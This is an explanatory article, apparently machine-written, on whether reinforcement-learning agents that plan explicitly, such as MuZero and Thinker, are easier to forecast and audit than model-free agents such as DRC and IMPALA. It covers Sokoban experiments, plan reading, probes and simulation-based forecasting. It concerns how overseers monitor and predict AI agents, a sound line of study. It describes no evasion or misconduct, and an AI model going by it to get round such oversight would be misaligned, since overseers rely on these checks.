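# Does explicit planning make learned agents easier to forecast and audit?

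## Planning agents, and what it means to forecast or audit them

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward, which is a number that scores the outcome. The agent's policy is the rule that maps its observations to an action, or to a probability for each possible action. Training adjusts the policy so that the agent collects more reward over the long run. Researchers have used the method on board games, video games, robots and cars.

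Some agents learn a world model as well as a policy. A world model predicts how the environment will respond to an action, so the agent can simulate an action before taking it. The agent gives the model the current state and a candidate action, then gives it the predicted state and another action, and so on. The resulting sequence of imagined states and actions is called a rollout. Model-free training uses no world model and updates the policy directly, based on the rewards from real actions.

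Anyone who oversees a planning agent wants to predict what it will do and find its faults before they cause harm. Planning seems to help with both, because an agent that has compared several courses of action must hold some record of the one it favors. The record's usefulness depends on whether a person can read it and whether the agent follows it, and agents differ considerably in both respects.

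### Three kinds of agent

Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, sorted agents into three kinds. An explicit planning agent uses a simulator or world model to search through possible futures before it acts. An implicit planning agent has no separate world model or search procedure, but its network forms and uses plans. A non-planning agent maps observations to actions and shows no sign of considering future action sequences. They compared two explicit planners, MuZero and Thinker, with DRC, which they classed as an implicit planner, and IMPALA, which they classed as non-planning.

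Anyone can identify an explicit planner from its code, because the search is written there. To tell an implicit planner from an agent that doesn't plan, researchers have to study the trained network or its behavior. An agent that looks reactive may turn out to plan once someone examines it more closely.

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, a DeepMind agent built from three learned functions. The first turns the agent's observations into a hidden state, a block of numbers. The second takes a hidden state and a candidate action and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state. The third takes a hidden state and returns a list of promising actions and a value, an estimate of all the reward still to come. MuZero uses these functions to run a Monte Carlo tree search. Starting from the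 present position, it follows a branch of possible actions, preferring branches that look good or that it has seldom visited, estimates the value of the position at the end, and passes that estimate back up the branch. It does this 800 times per move in board games and 50 times in Atari video games. Better first actions accumulate more visits, and MuZero picks its real action according to the visit counts. It then observes the new position and searches again.

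MuZero repeats the search at every step, so an overseer can't assume it will follow the best branch from one turn on the next. Its hidden states are trained only to lead to the right rewards, values and action choices, so they need not resemble the real board. An overseer can therefore read the moves in a rollout of the original MuZero, but not the positions. For their 2024 comparison, Chung and colleagues gave MuZero a world model that predicts the actual picture of the board, which makes their version easier to read than the original.

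That substitute world model came from *Thinker* (Chung, Anokhin and Krueger, 2023), which lets the agent learn how to search, whereas MuZero's designers wrote its search procedure by hand. Before each real move, the agent gets a set number of imaginary moves, typically 19, in the world model. At each imaginary step it picks an action and decides whether to continue from the predicted state or return to the present. A depth limit eventually forces it to return, because a learned model may be inaccurate far ahead. The agent sees a summary of its rollouts, including the average and best predicted returns and how often it has tried each action. Only real moves are rewarded, so the agent learns to use the model in whatever way improves its results in the real environment, and it may learn to ignore the model altogether. In a published example from the puzzle game Sokoban, the agent generated four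 rollouts that pushed different boxes toward their targets, then followed the third for its next five real moves. An observer could have watched that plan as a series of pictures before the agent carried it out.

IMPALA (Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues, 2018) is strictly a training method, designed to spread training over many machines. Many copies of the agent play and send their experience to a central learner, which improves a policy and a value function. When an action turns out better than the value function had estimated, the learner makes that action more likely in that state, and when it turns out worse, less likely. A correction called V-trace accounts for the copies playing with a slightly outdated policy. No part of the method predicts the next state. For their IMPALA agent, Chung, Niekum and Krueger used an image-processing network and removed its memory component, so the agent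 computes each move in a single pass from the current image.

DRC, short for Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, shares IMPALA's training algorithm, so the difference between the two lies in the network. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, assembled it from standard parts and built in no planning procedure. Its layers have memory, and the memory keeps the layout of the board, with a set of activations for every square. The network also runs several times before each move. The version that researchers usually study, DRC(3,3), has three layers and passes through them three times, which makes nine layer updates per action. If *s* is the network's memory, *i* the encoded picture of the board and *f* one pass through the layers, then

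$$s_t = f(f(f(s_{t-1}, i_t), i_t), i_t)$$

Nothing in this formula mentions a future state or a candidate action. The repeated passes only give the network room to compute.

Guez and colleagues used behavior to test whether DRC plans. They found that it copes with new layouts, learns from modest amounts of data, and does better with extra time to compute. A good enough set of rules of thumb might also pass these tests. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) therefore required that the agent internally form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act under their influence. They found internal evidence of all three in a DRC agent. Other detailed studies of the network include *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) and *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025).

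Newer designs are harder to classify. The agent in *Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026) is a single network, with no separate model, that proposes an action, generates an image of the outcome, and continues planning from that image. It still belongs with the explicit planners because it produces each imagined future as an image and depends on those images. Replacing them with blank images cut its success rate on four-box Sokoban puzzles from 40% to 1%.

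### Why Sokoban

All of these planning agents have played Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player walks around a small walled grid and has to get every box onto a target square. The player can push a box one square by walking into it, but cannot pull it. A box pushed into a corner is therefore stuck, and unless that corner is a target, the level is lost, though the player may keep moving for a long time before the loss shows. Blocking one box with another can also make the level unsolvable. A player who judges each push by how much closer it brings a box to a target will sooner or later make one of these mistakes.

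A generator produces the levels, typically on a 10×10 grid with four boxes. Agents face layouts they have never seen, so memorizing solutions does not help. Sokoban in general is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the puzzle. For an overseer, it is still a relatively easy test because it has no randomness or hidden information. A forecaster can see everything the agent can see, which is seldom true in traffic.

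A high score in Sokoban is weak evidence of planning. The model-free baselines in *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) solved fewer than 60% of levels after a billion training steps, which suggested that the game required an explicit model. Two years later, Guez and colleagues trained for as long and reached 99% with DRC, but they also reached 96% with a large conventional image network that has no repeated passes. Either that network also plans or well-trained reactions are enough to solve much of Sokoban, and we can't tell which from the solve rate. The game is still not trivial for general-purpose systems. In *Train An Imaginative Agent*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 32% of four-box puzzles and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 3%, with an updated view of the board after every move.

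### Forecasts of actions and forecasts of events

A forecast assigns a probability in advance to an agent's later actions, or to an event that they would cause. Chung and colleagues define both for a trained agent whose policy no longer changes. Write *S* for a state, *A* for an action, *t* for the present step and *L* for the number of steps that the forecast covers. An action forecast is the probability of each possible sequence of the next *L* actions, given the present state and the action that the agent is taking now:

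$$P(A_{t+1}, A_{t+2}, \ldots, A_{t+L} \mid S_t, A_t)$$

An event forecast needs a yes-or-no test, *g*, that an observer can apply to any state and action. It is the probability that the test comes out as yes at least once within *L* steps:

$$P\big(g(S_{t+k}, A_{t+k}) = 1 \text{ for some } k \text{ from } 1 \text{ to } L \mid S_t, A_t\big)$$

An action forecast predicts what an agent will do, such as whether a self-driving car will turn left or right in the next minute, while an event forecast predicts whether something will happen, such as the car running a red light in that minute. For Sokoban, Chung, Niekum and Krueger set *L* to 5 and used a harmless event. They painted a random empty square blue and tried to predict whether the agent would stand on it within five steps. The color doesn't affect reward, so the agent has no reason to keep track of it, and the same is true of many events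 that matter to people.

A complete copy of the policy is not enough to determine either forecast, because the policy gives an action for every state but the forecaster does not know which states will occur. The forecaster could compute the probabilities directly only with a perfect model of the environment as well.

Forecasting an agent's actions is usually harder than forecasting an event. An agent that can move in four directions has 1,024 possible sequences of five moves, and many of them cross the same blue square, so a forecaster can get the event right and the actions wrong. A forecaster can also predict every intended action correctly and still be unsure of the agent's position, if the floor is slippery and moves sometimes fail. An event forecast also differs from an expected count. If an agent is certain to stand on the blue square at two of the next five steps, the expected count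 is 2, while the probability that it stands there at least once is 1.

### What an audit adds

A forecast predicts what an agent will do, while an audit also examines why it acts as it does and what faults it has. The forum post *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* repeats an example from the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah that shows how the two can differ. One program plays tic-tac-toe by using the rules to search for the best move, and another looks up its move in a table. They play identically, so the same forecasts apply to both. In the searching program, an auditor can check the rules and the scoring of final positions, and a mistake in either would explain many related bad moves. In the table, an auditor can only check the entries one by one.

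The same is true of the red light, where more is at stake. Suppose a forecaster gives a car a 30% chance of running the light. The camera may have missed the light, the world model may be wrongly predicting an empty crossing, or the reward function may give too much weight to saved time. Each fault needs a different repair, but the forecast is 30% in every case. An auditor might also discover that the world model leaves out cyclists, which is a serious fault but doesn't affect forecasts for the next minute if no cyclist is in the street.

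A forecast can soon be checked against what the agent does. Mistakes in an audit are rarely caught as quickly, because an explanation can sound right and fit all the behavior seen so far but still be wrong. However, Chung and colleagues point out that a false alarm from a forecast may lead an operator to shut down an agent that would have done nothing wrong.

### The blocked route

Whether planners are easier to forecast depends on what the forecaster knows, as a small example shows. An agent carries parcels from a depot to a shop. One route takes 4 steps and the other takes 6, and the agent loses a point for each step. After the agent has made twenty deliveries by the short route, a parked truck blocks that route two steps from the depot.

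The first case is a planner whose world model now includes the truck. Its rollouts along the short route no longer reach the destination, and its rollouts along the long route cost 6, so it takes the long route on its next trip.

A habit-driven agent has no model. Suppose it stores one number for each route, the number of steps it has learned to expect, and takes the route with the lower number. The truck changes neither number, so the agent sets out as before, walks two steps, meets the truck, walks two steps back and goes around, for a total of 10 steps. If learning moves the stored number a tenth of the way toward each new result, the short route's number rises from 4 to 4.6, then to about 5.1, 5.6 and 6.1. The agent doesn't choose the long route from the start until the fifth trip, and it never does if engineers have switched learning off.

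A forecaster who has only the log of twenty deliveries predicts the short route for both agents. This matches the habit-driven agent's opening moves but is wrong for the planner. Another forecaster, who knows that the shop is the goal and has seen the truck, predicts the detour for both. The planner does take it, but the prediction is wrong for the habit-driven agent on four trips in a row. Knowing about the goal and the blockage helps predict an agent that responds to them, so the forecaster also needs to know which kind of agent is making the delivery. The hardest thing to predict is when the habit-driven agent will change its route, because that depends on a learning rate that twenty identical deliveries do not reveal.

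The example favors the planner by assuming that its model is up to date. If the model still shows an open street, the planner will plan a route straight through the truck, so a forecaster has to know what is in the model as well as what is in the street. The example also understates how well model-free agents can adapt. A reactive network that met thousands of obstructed layouts in training may turn aside as soon as the truck comes into view. Under *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?*, one commenter objects that strong model-free game players seem to pursue goals too, and that there is no sharp line between habit and goal-direction. That seems right, and it means that the training method alone is not enough to predict how an agent will respond to a change.

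### Four views of how to oversee an agent

Some people think overseers should read an explicit planner's rollouts, because these already contain most of the forecast. Others would run a copy of the agent, whether or not it plans explicitly, in a model of its environment and watch what the copy does. A third group wants to decode hidden plans with probes, which are small classifiers trained to read one piece of information from a network's activations. They hope to make agents that weren't built to plan as transparent as explicit planners. Skeptics trust a plan only when some mechanism outside the agent makes it do what it announced.

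Experiments could at least partly settle the disagreements between these views. Reading the plan works only if the agent follows it, and MuZero can change course at every step. Simulation works only if the overseer's model of the environment is accurate enough for the copy to keep behaving like the original. Decoding may find something that merely accompanies the action rather than something the network uses when it acts. Enforcement ensures that the agent follows its plan but makes it less flexible, so an agent bound to yesterday's plan drives up to the truck and stops. People also disagree about how much access overseers will get to an agent's internals, and how much capability developers would give up by choosing an architecture for its readable plans.

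## Reading the agent's plan as a forecast

An agent that searches before it acts has to predict its own later behavior. The value of a push in Sokoban depends on the pushes that follow it, so MuZero can't evaluate a move without working out what it would probably do next. When it moves, the computer's memory already holds a rough forecast of its next few actions, which an overseer can copy with almost no extra computation. Training also puts some pressure on the forecast to be accurate, because an agent whose forecasts were badly wrong would choose worse moves and collect less reward. A reactive agent produces no comparable forecast because it computes only the action it is about to take.

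The weak point of this argument is that a search only has to find a good first move, which it can do without getting the later ones right. A planner also simulates many courses of action that it then rejects. Chung and colleagues (2023) saw Thinker abandon rollouts in which a box had just become stuck. In Breakout, a video game about bouncing a ball off a paddle, it sometimes missed the ball in a rollout and then hit it in the real game. Anyone who took that rollout as a forecast would have predicted a miss. A forecaster therefore has to work out which of the simulated plans the agent will follow.

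### Five moves ahead in Sokoban

In their 2024 comparison, Chung and colleagues tested how well a neural network can predict an agent's actions. They trained MuZero, Thinker, DRC and IMPALA for 25 million steps of play each, then froze the policies and recorded the agents playing. They used between 1,000 and 50,000 recorded examples to train a second network, the predictor, to name the five actions that would follow the agent's current one. They tested the predictor on separate levels and counted a prediction as correct only if all five actions were right.

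One version of the predictor received only the board and the agent's current action. Another also received part of the agent's inner state, the intermediate computations behind that action. This extra input differed by agent because the four agents compute different things. MuZero's predictor received the most visited rollout, which is the line of play its search explored most often. Thinker's predictor received every rollout and the search tree they form. DRC and IMPALA have no rollouts, so their predictors received raw activations.

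| Agent | Inner state given to the predictor | Effect on action forecasts | Effect on blue-square forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | Most visited rollout | Accuracy rose from 40% to 87% | Large gain |
| Thinker | All rollouts and the search tree | Large gain | Large gain |
| DRC | Hidden states of the memory layers | Moderate gain | No gain |
| IMPALA | Last convolutional (image-processing) layer | Moderate gain | No gain |

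The 40% baseline is already respectable, given how many five-move sequences are possible. Seeing the rollout cut the predictor's failure rate from 60% to 13%. The gain for IMPALA is less clear, as it is described as moderate in the paper but minimal in the slides Chung and colleagues presented. Either way, the predictor got at least a little help from an agent that showed no sign of planning. This makes sense because the last layer of an image network has already picked out the board features that matter to the agent.

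For the blue square, Chung and colleagues measured success by the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted events that happened with the share of actual events that were predicted. A predictor that always answers "no" therefore scores zero. With MuZero and Thinker, the predictor could check whether the player ended up on the blue square in the imagined pictures of the board. DRC and IMPALA did not need to represent the square. For that reason, Chung and colleagues concluded that events are generally harder to forecast than actions, even though there are far fewer possible answers.

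The predictor could have forecast DRC's five moves and then traced them on the board to see whether they crossed the square. The lack of gain suggests that it did not learn to do this. An overseer could code the tracing by hand for Sokoban, because the rules are simple, but would need a model of other people's behavior to trace a car's plan.

### How quickly errors add up

Whether 87% is good enough depends on how far ahead the overseer needs to see. Suppose that the predictor has the same chance *p* of getting each move right and that its errors are independent. The chance of getting *n* moves right in a row is then *pⁿ*, which gives

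$$p = 0.87^{1/5} \approx 0.973, \qquad p^{20} = 0.87^{4} \approx 0.57$$

An accuracy of 87% over five moves means about 97% per move, and would mean about 57% over twenty. The same calculation for the predictor without the plan gives 83% per move and less than 3% over twenty. With the plan, a forecast has even odds of being right at about 25 moves, compared with about 4 without it. That is a big improvement, but 25 moves cover only two and a half seconds for a controller that makes ten decisions a second.

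Errors are probably not independent. If most failures come from a few confusing positions, forecasts from other positions will stay accurate for longer than the formula implies. Alternatively, accuracy may drop with depth. A tree search visits the later moves of a branch less often than the early ones, so it examines them less thoroughly. The world models also had limited training in predicting far ahead. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained the original MuZero's model on sequences of five hypothetical steps, and Thinker's standard settings limit each rollout to five. A forecast of twenty moves would extend well past the end of such a plan.

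Move sequences decoded from a language model agent were right more often than independent errors would predict before the agent reasoned, and less often afterwards. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B move through grid mazes and trained small networks to decode its next ten moves from its activations. Just before the model began its written reasoning, the best decoder got the first move right 41.5% of the time and all of the first five right 7.3% of the time. Independent errors at the first-move rate would have given about 1% for all five. After the reasoning, the decoder got the first move right 66.5% of the time, which would imply 13% for all five, but the actual figure was below 7.3%.

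The most likely explanation for the slow decline before reasoning is that some mazes are easy to forecast all the way through, although 7.3% of the 300 test trajectories is only about 22. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's activations toward its next move and away from the longer route. If so, an overseer who wants the longest possible forecast should read the agent before it reasons, even though its next move is clearer afterward.

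Designers may be able to lengthen the plan. In their 2023 experiments, Chung and colleagues raised Thinker's depth limit from five steps to ten. The agent learned Sokoban more slowly at first but ended up playing about as well, and it used the extra depth to search further ahead. They did not measure whether it then followed those longer rollouts.

### A new search at every step

Because MuZero searches again after every move, its plan can change even when the first move works as the agent expected. For example, a search might give 52 visits to a plan for pushing the left box and 48 to a plan for pushing the right one, where both plans begin with a step up. After that step, the next search extends one move further, finds that pushing the left box would block a corridor, and switches to the right box. An overseer who relied on the first plan would predict only the first move correctly. The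 nearly equal visit counts would have been a useful warning, but a predictor that receives only the most visited rollout doesn't get them.

The 87% already accounts for replanning, because the agent ran a new search before each of the five forecast moves. The figure is high partly because later searches usually confirmed the earlier plan. That is likely in Sokoban because the agent sees the whole board and nothing moves unless the player moves it. In traffic, other drivers would keep giving the agent reasons to change its plan.

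An overseer could ask for an agent that isn't allowed to replan, but the agent might then perform much worse. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026), a planner that never checked its imagined states against reality succeeded in 23% of episodes with five-step rollouts and 36% with thirty-step rollouts. When it executed one step, observed the result and planned again, those figures rose to 30% and 52%. Replanning helped more with the longer rollouts, which would also give an overseer more to read.

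Coad, Ault and colleagues (2022), in *A Framework for Predictable Actor-Critic Control*, tried a compromise in which the agent keeps its old plan unless following it becomes too costly. The agent stores a queue of imagined actions. At each step it compares the estimated value of the next queued action with the value of the action that its policy would choose now. If the queued action is worse by more than a tolerance ε, the agent discards the plan from that point and makes a new one. With accurate value estimates, each step sacrifices at most ε. A loss *k* steps away counts for only γᵏ as much, where γ is the discount factor, so the total loss is at most

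$$\varepsilon + \gamma\varepsilon + \gamma^2\varepsilon + \cdots = \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

Coad and colleagues used γ = 0.98, which makes the limit 50ε. In a simulated lunar lander, the agent fixed its actions an average of 12 steps ahead with little or no loss of performance, and in two simulated walking robots it fixed them 5 and 4 steps ahead. In two harder bodies, a cheetah and a humanoid, it fixed them only 3 and 2 steps ahead, and performance fell by about 22%. They calculated these lengths in hindsight by counting how many steps before each action the agent had settled on it. At the time, an observer could not be sure that the agent would keep to the next 12 actions, because the rule allows it to replan whenever keeping the old plan seems likely to reduce performance too much.

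Some recent robots follow their plans for much longer. World action models predict future camera images together with the actions that should produce them, and the robot typically executes a whole block of actions before planning again. *When to Trust Imagination* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared block lengths using one trained model on 50 simulated tasks with randomized conditions. The robot succeeded 83.8% of the time when it replanned after 16 actions and 87.4% when it replanned after 64. So following a plan for longer doesn't always reduce performance, and here it also made the robot easier to forecast.

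They then added a small network that compares the predicted images with the real ones during execution and triggers a new plan when its confidence in the remaining actions drops below 0.5. Success rose to 88.2% with almost the same number of planning calls as the 64-action version. On six physical-robot tasks, the average success rate improved by about 13% over fixed blocks of 64. In one simulated attempt to hang up a mug, the robot executed its first 64 actions, stopped 32 actions into the second block, and finished with a new plan of 6 actions. A forecaster who had read the second block would have been right for 32 actions and then wrong. If overseers could also see the confidence score, they would know when the robot was about to replace its plan.

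Even a robot that executes every planned action may not produce the future it imagined. *XGenAct* (2026) includes a 40-step example from a successful trial in which a robot puts meat on a grill, and the imagined and simulated frames show the same grasp, movement and placement. *Is the Future Compatible?* (2026) includes failures in which the robot missed its grasp, ran into something or put an object in the wrong place, while the predicted images showed a different outcome. In such cases, an overseer can forecast every action correctly and still miss the failures, which are the events the overseer most wants to know about.

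### A predictable agent or a readable plan

MuZero's rollout is a list of moves, which is close to the answer the predictor has to give. DRC's hidden states are a large block of numbers, and the predictor has to learn what they mean from at most 50,000 examples. The difference in results may therefore reflect the format of the information more than how predictable the two agents are.

Adding the plan more than doubled the predictor's accuracy. Yet if a greedy planner computes its plan from the current board by a fixed procedure, the plan can't contain any information about the planner's future actions that wasn't already in the board. By the data processing inequality, processing a signal can't increase its mutual information with anything else.

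Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, resolve this by measuring information relative to what an observer can compute. Their example is an encrypted message. An observer with unlimited computing power can recover the text, so encryption hides nothing in Shannon's sense, but for everyone else decryption makes the message far more useful. Let 𝒱 be the set of prediction rules available to an observer. The observer's remaining uncertainty about *Y* after seeing *X* is the average log loss of the best rule in that set:

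$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E\big[-\log f[X](Y)\big]$$

Here *f*[*X*](*Y*) is the probability that rule *f* assigns to the true outcome. *Conditional probing* (2021) uses this quantity to measure what a representation adds to a baseline. If *B* is the board with the current action and *Z* is the plan, the usable information that the plan adds is

$$I_{\mathcal V}(Z\to Y\mid B)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid B)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid B,Z)$$

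The comparison between predictors with and without MuZero's rollout has the same structure but uses accuracy instead of log loss. Its result depends on both the predictor and the agent. A predictor that could reproduce MuZero's search from the board would gain nothing from seeing the plan, while a weaker one might gain even more than 47 percentage points. The experiment shows that MuZero's plan saves a limited predictor a lot of work. This is useful because every real overseer is a limited predictor, but the experiment doesn't show that MuZero is inherently more predictable than DRC.

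Other evidence also suggests that format affects how easily an agent can be forecast. Chung and colleagues forecast DRC and IMPALA by running copies of them in an accurate simulator, and these forecasts were even better than the ones they made from the explicit planners' plans. Bush and colleagues later decoded plans from DRC by looking for them square by square, although probes for its action a given number of steps ahead barely beat their baseline. The same network can look opaque or readable depending on what the probe is trained to predict.

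A fairer comparison would give the predictor every agent's plan in the same format. Researchers could translate DRC's decoded plan into a list of moves, or give the predictor MuZero's hidden states instead of its rollout. They could also show the predictor which moves MuZero's policy network favors before any search. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero played Atari games well even with a single simulation per move, so the policy network had learned much of what search finds. If the predictor could forecast well from the policy network's preferences alone, search would explain less of MuZero's predictability.

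The agents may also have differed in skill. After 20 million steps of Sokoban in the 2023 experiments, Chung and colleagues measured solve rates of 88% for Thinker, 68% for their own version of DRC, 14% for an IMPALA agent and 0% for the original MuZero. These figures don't apply directly to the 2024 agents, which trained for slightly longer and included a MuZero with a better world model. But if large gaps remained, comparing the agents would partly mean comparing good players with bad ones. The rise from 40% to 87% avoids this problem because it concerns the same agent with and without its plan.

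### Beyond one game

The agents in the 2024 comparison were greedy, meaning they always took their top-ranked action. If an agent chooses at random among good actions, even a perfect forecaster will sometimes be wrong. For example, if it takes its favorite action 90% of the time, the best single guess about five moves will be right only 59% of the time, even if the overseer can read the plan clearly. The same would be true of the original MuZero whenever its visit counts are spread over several moves, because it samples actions in proportion to those counts.

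Chung and colleagues also chose to make the board visible, using a world model with an additional loss for predicting what the board would look like. Without that loss, a rollout would still list the planned moves, but the predictor would have no pictures in which to look for the blue square. Auditors would have to examine separately what ordinary MuZero models represent.

A clear predicted image can still omit important things. In the Thinker experiments, a world model trained to minimize its error over all pixels produced sharp images of Breakout with the ball missing, because the ball takes up only a few pixels. Chung and colleagues fixed this by comparing predicted and real frames using features that the network uses to choose actions and estimate value. This keeps the ball in the image, but it may omit things the agent doesn't need, which could include pedestrians if the reward doesn't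 depend on them.

No one appears to have repeated the four-agent comparison in another game. The maze study by Arghal and colleagues is one of the closest extensions, but they compared their decoders with random guessing, which gets five moves right about 0.1% of the time, and not with a predictor that saw only the maze. We therefore can't tell from the study how much the activations add. Changing the activations at a single layer, at the positions they tested, also did not change the model's actions, so the decoded moves may be a by-product of the computation that controls the agent.

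A stronger reason to read plans may be to forecast what an agent will do in situations the forecaster has never seen. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) describes two internal models that fit the same observations but lead to opposite decisions after someone intervenes in the environment. More recordings of the agent's ordinary behavior would not reveal which model it uses. The paper calls an agent weakly predictable in a changed environment if an observer can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one. Weak predictability is enough for safety if the observer can rule out the dangerous decision.

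An explicit planner could help here, since two agents with different world models may simulate different futures before either acts. An overseer could present the changed situation, read the rollouts and stop the agent if necessary. The Sokoban experiment supports this use only indirectly, because the researchers trained and tested the predictor on the same kind of puzzle. A direct test would be to train the predictor in one environment, change the environment so that the agent behaves differently, and check whether the predictor can still read the plan.

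## Forecasting an agent by running a copy in simulation

An overseer who can run a copy of an agent in a good model of its surroundings may not need to read any plan. The method works for reactive agents as well as planners, because the copy runs the same program as the original and nobody has to interpret its internals. It also handles replanning, because a copy that searches again at every simulated step will switch plans when the original would. If this is right, an agent's architecture matters little for forecasting, and overseers should spend their effort on the simulator.

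The overseer can also use a simulation to find out things that a plan doesn't specify. The overseer can check the simulated states for any event, even one the agent has no reason to track, and can start the simulation from a situation that hasn't come up yet, such as a newly blocked street.

### What the overseer needs

Let π be the agent's policy and *W* a world model that returns the next observation. Starting from the current state and action, the overseer alternates between the two:

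$$\hat S_{t+1}=W(S_t,A_t),\quad \hat A_{t+1}=\pi(\hat S_{t+1}),\quad \hat S_{t+2}=W(\hat S_{t+1},\hat A_{t+1}),\ \ldots$$

The hats mark simulated quantities. The simulated actions are the action forecast, and applying the yes-or-no test *g* at each step gives the event forecast. If the agent has memory, as DRC does, the copy must start with the same memory contents as the original.

One run is enough only if neither the policy nor the environment involves chance. Otherwise the overseer has to run the simulation many times and count how often the event occurs, which takes a lot of computation if the event is rare. If an event has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in each run, there is a 37% chance that it never occurs in 1,000 runs, and about 3,000 runs are needed to bring that chance below 5%.

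The model must also predict the agent's inputs. If the agent sees camera images, the model has to predict camera images, so Chung and colleagues warn that the method may not suit self-driving cars. A model that predicts only hidden states, like the original MuZero's, would not be enough.

Simulating a planner takes more computation because it searches again at every simulated step. In the 2024 comparison, MuZero ran 100 simulations per search, so a five-move forecast would take about 500, whereas IMPALA would need only five passes through its network. The world model must also stay accurate over ten steps instead of five, because the search for the fifth move starts five steps into the future and extends another five. Chung and colleagues therefore simulated only DRC and IMPALA. They did not test whether simulating a planner gives better forecasts than reading its plan.

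### Results with an accurate model

Chung and colleagues trained a world model alongside each of the two agents. The agents never used these models to choose actions. The researchers ran each agent in its model for five steps and gave the resulting rollout to a predictor network, which could learn to correct for consistent errors in the simulation.

Simulation produced better forecasts for DRC and IMPALA than the explicit planners' plans did for those planners, including MuZero, whose plans had raised accuracy from 40% to 87%. Simulation also helped with the blue-square forecasts, where the two agents' activations had not, because the simulated boards showed both the player and the square. With a good simulator, an agent that showed no sign of planning was easier to forecast than one that searched.

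Conditions in Sokoban were close to ideal, because the learned model was nearly the same as the real game. Simulation also gave the predictor more information than MuZero's plan did. The plan contains only what the search found before the first move, while a simulation records how the policy responds to each new position. The result supports the view that architecture matters little for forecasting when the simulator is excellent, but overseers will often have only a worse one.

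### Three damaged models

Chung and colleagues repeated the experiment in three settings that made an accurate model hard to learn:

- **A smaller model.** They cut the number of channels in the model's recurrent part from 128 to 32. In one example, the model pushed a box through a wall and lost the blue square.
- **Failed moves.** The environment replaced 25% of the agent's actions with no action. The model could predict only one outcome for each action, so the player gradually faded from its pictures.
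- **A misreported position.** The game displayed the player at a random position within one step of the true one. The player disappeared from the predicted pictures altogether.

Action forecasts based on the planners' plans generally lost less accuracy than those based on simulations of DRC and IMPALA. Chung and colleagues suggest that a planner can work with poor predictions of what the future will look like. MuZero's tree search, for example, needs good predictions of reward and value, but not of the board. A simulated reactive agent has to choose its actions from the predicted board. If the player is missing from that board, the agent faces an input unlike anything in its training and may do something it would never do in the real game.

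Plans were better for forecasting events in some cases and simulation in others, probably because a correct list of moves doesn't help much when the predicted picture is missing the player or the square.

Another reason to expect plans to stay more accurate than simulations is that an agent acts on its own model's mistakes. If MuZero's model lets boxes pass through walls, MuZero will choose real moves on that basis, and its plan will reflect the mistake. The same mistake in an overseer's simulator doesn't affect the real agent, so it only makes the forecast worse.

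This also makes the comparison hard to interpret. MuZero and Thinker trained with the flawed models from the start and learned to act with them. DRC and IMPALA never relied on theirs, and in the small-model setting they played about as well as before. The experiment therefore doesn't show how readable a plan would be if the planner's model went wrong after training, by accident or through tampering. The other two settings changed the game as well as the model, and every agent played badly when the position was misreported. Chung and colleagues also trained only one agent of each type per damaged setting, compared with three in the main experiment. A cleaner test would be to forecast one trained planner both from its plan and from a separate simulator, and damage only the simulator.

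### How well models predict text environments

Language agents may be easier to simulate than robots because much of what they observe is text, which another language model can generate. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes one such model, which covers seven domains, including command-line terminals, web search and calls to software tools. It predicts the next observation from the history and the agent's latest action. But the text an agent sees can fail to show changes in the environment. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) gives the example of deleting a file, which may produce no informative output. A simulator that loses track of the deletion will predict the wrong result when the agent later tries to open the file.

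Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, trained small language models to act as the environment and tested them in two ways. They first counted how often the model predicted the next observation and the success signal exactly. They then let agents act inside the model, replayed the same actions in the real environment, and divided the success rate by the one the agents achieved when they acted there directly. A consistency ratio of 1 means that actions chosen in the simulation worked as often as actions chosen in reality. These are the results for their model based on Qwen2.5-7B:

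| Environment | Next step exactly right | Average consistency ratio |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 99.9% | 0.96 |
| ScienceWorld (school science experiments) | 98.6% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 70.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 79.1% | 0.67 |
| StableToolBench (software tools) | 48.9% | Not tested (single-step tasks) |

The two highest scores were in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, where Li and colleagues gave the model the advantage of a full description of the initial state. An overseer may not know some of those details, such as what is inside a closed drawer. In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model of ALFWorld exactly predicted 99.7% of observations that followed from what the agent had already seen, but only 26% of those that revealed new objects.

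Exact wording is also a poor guide to whether a simulation will forecast behavior. TextWorld has a lower exact score than WebShop but a much higher consistency ratio, partly because many different sentences can describe the same room. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond State Consistency*, propose a more relevant standard. If *h* is the history, *s* the real observation and *ŝ* the simulated one, the agent should be equally likely to take each action after either:

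$$\pi(\cdot\mid h,\hat s)=\pi(\cdot\mid h,s)$$

Simulation-based forecasting requires a simulated page that leads the agent to the same next action as the real page. A page can fail to do this even when its text nearly matches the original. When Huang and colleagues deleted the product an agent was looking for from a shopping page, the altered page still scored 0.96 out of 1 for word overlap with the original. Deleting irrelevant products instead lowered the score to 0.80, although the agent's next action stayed the same.

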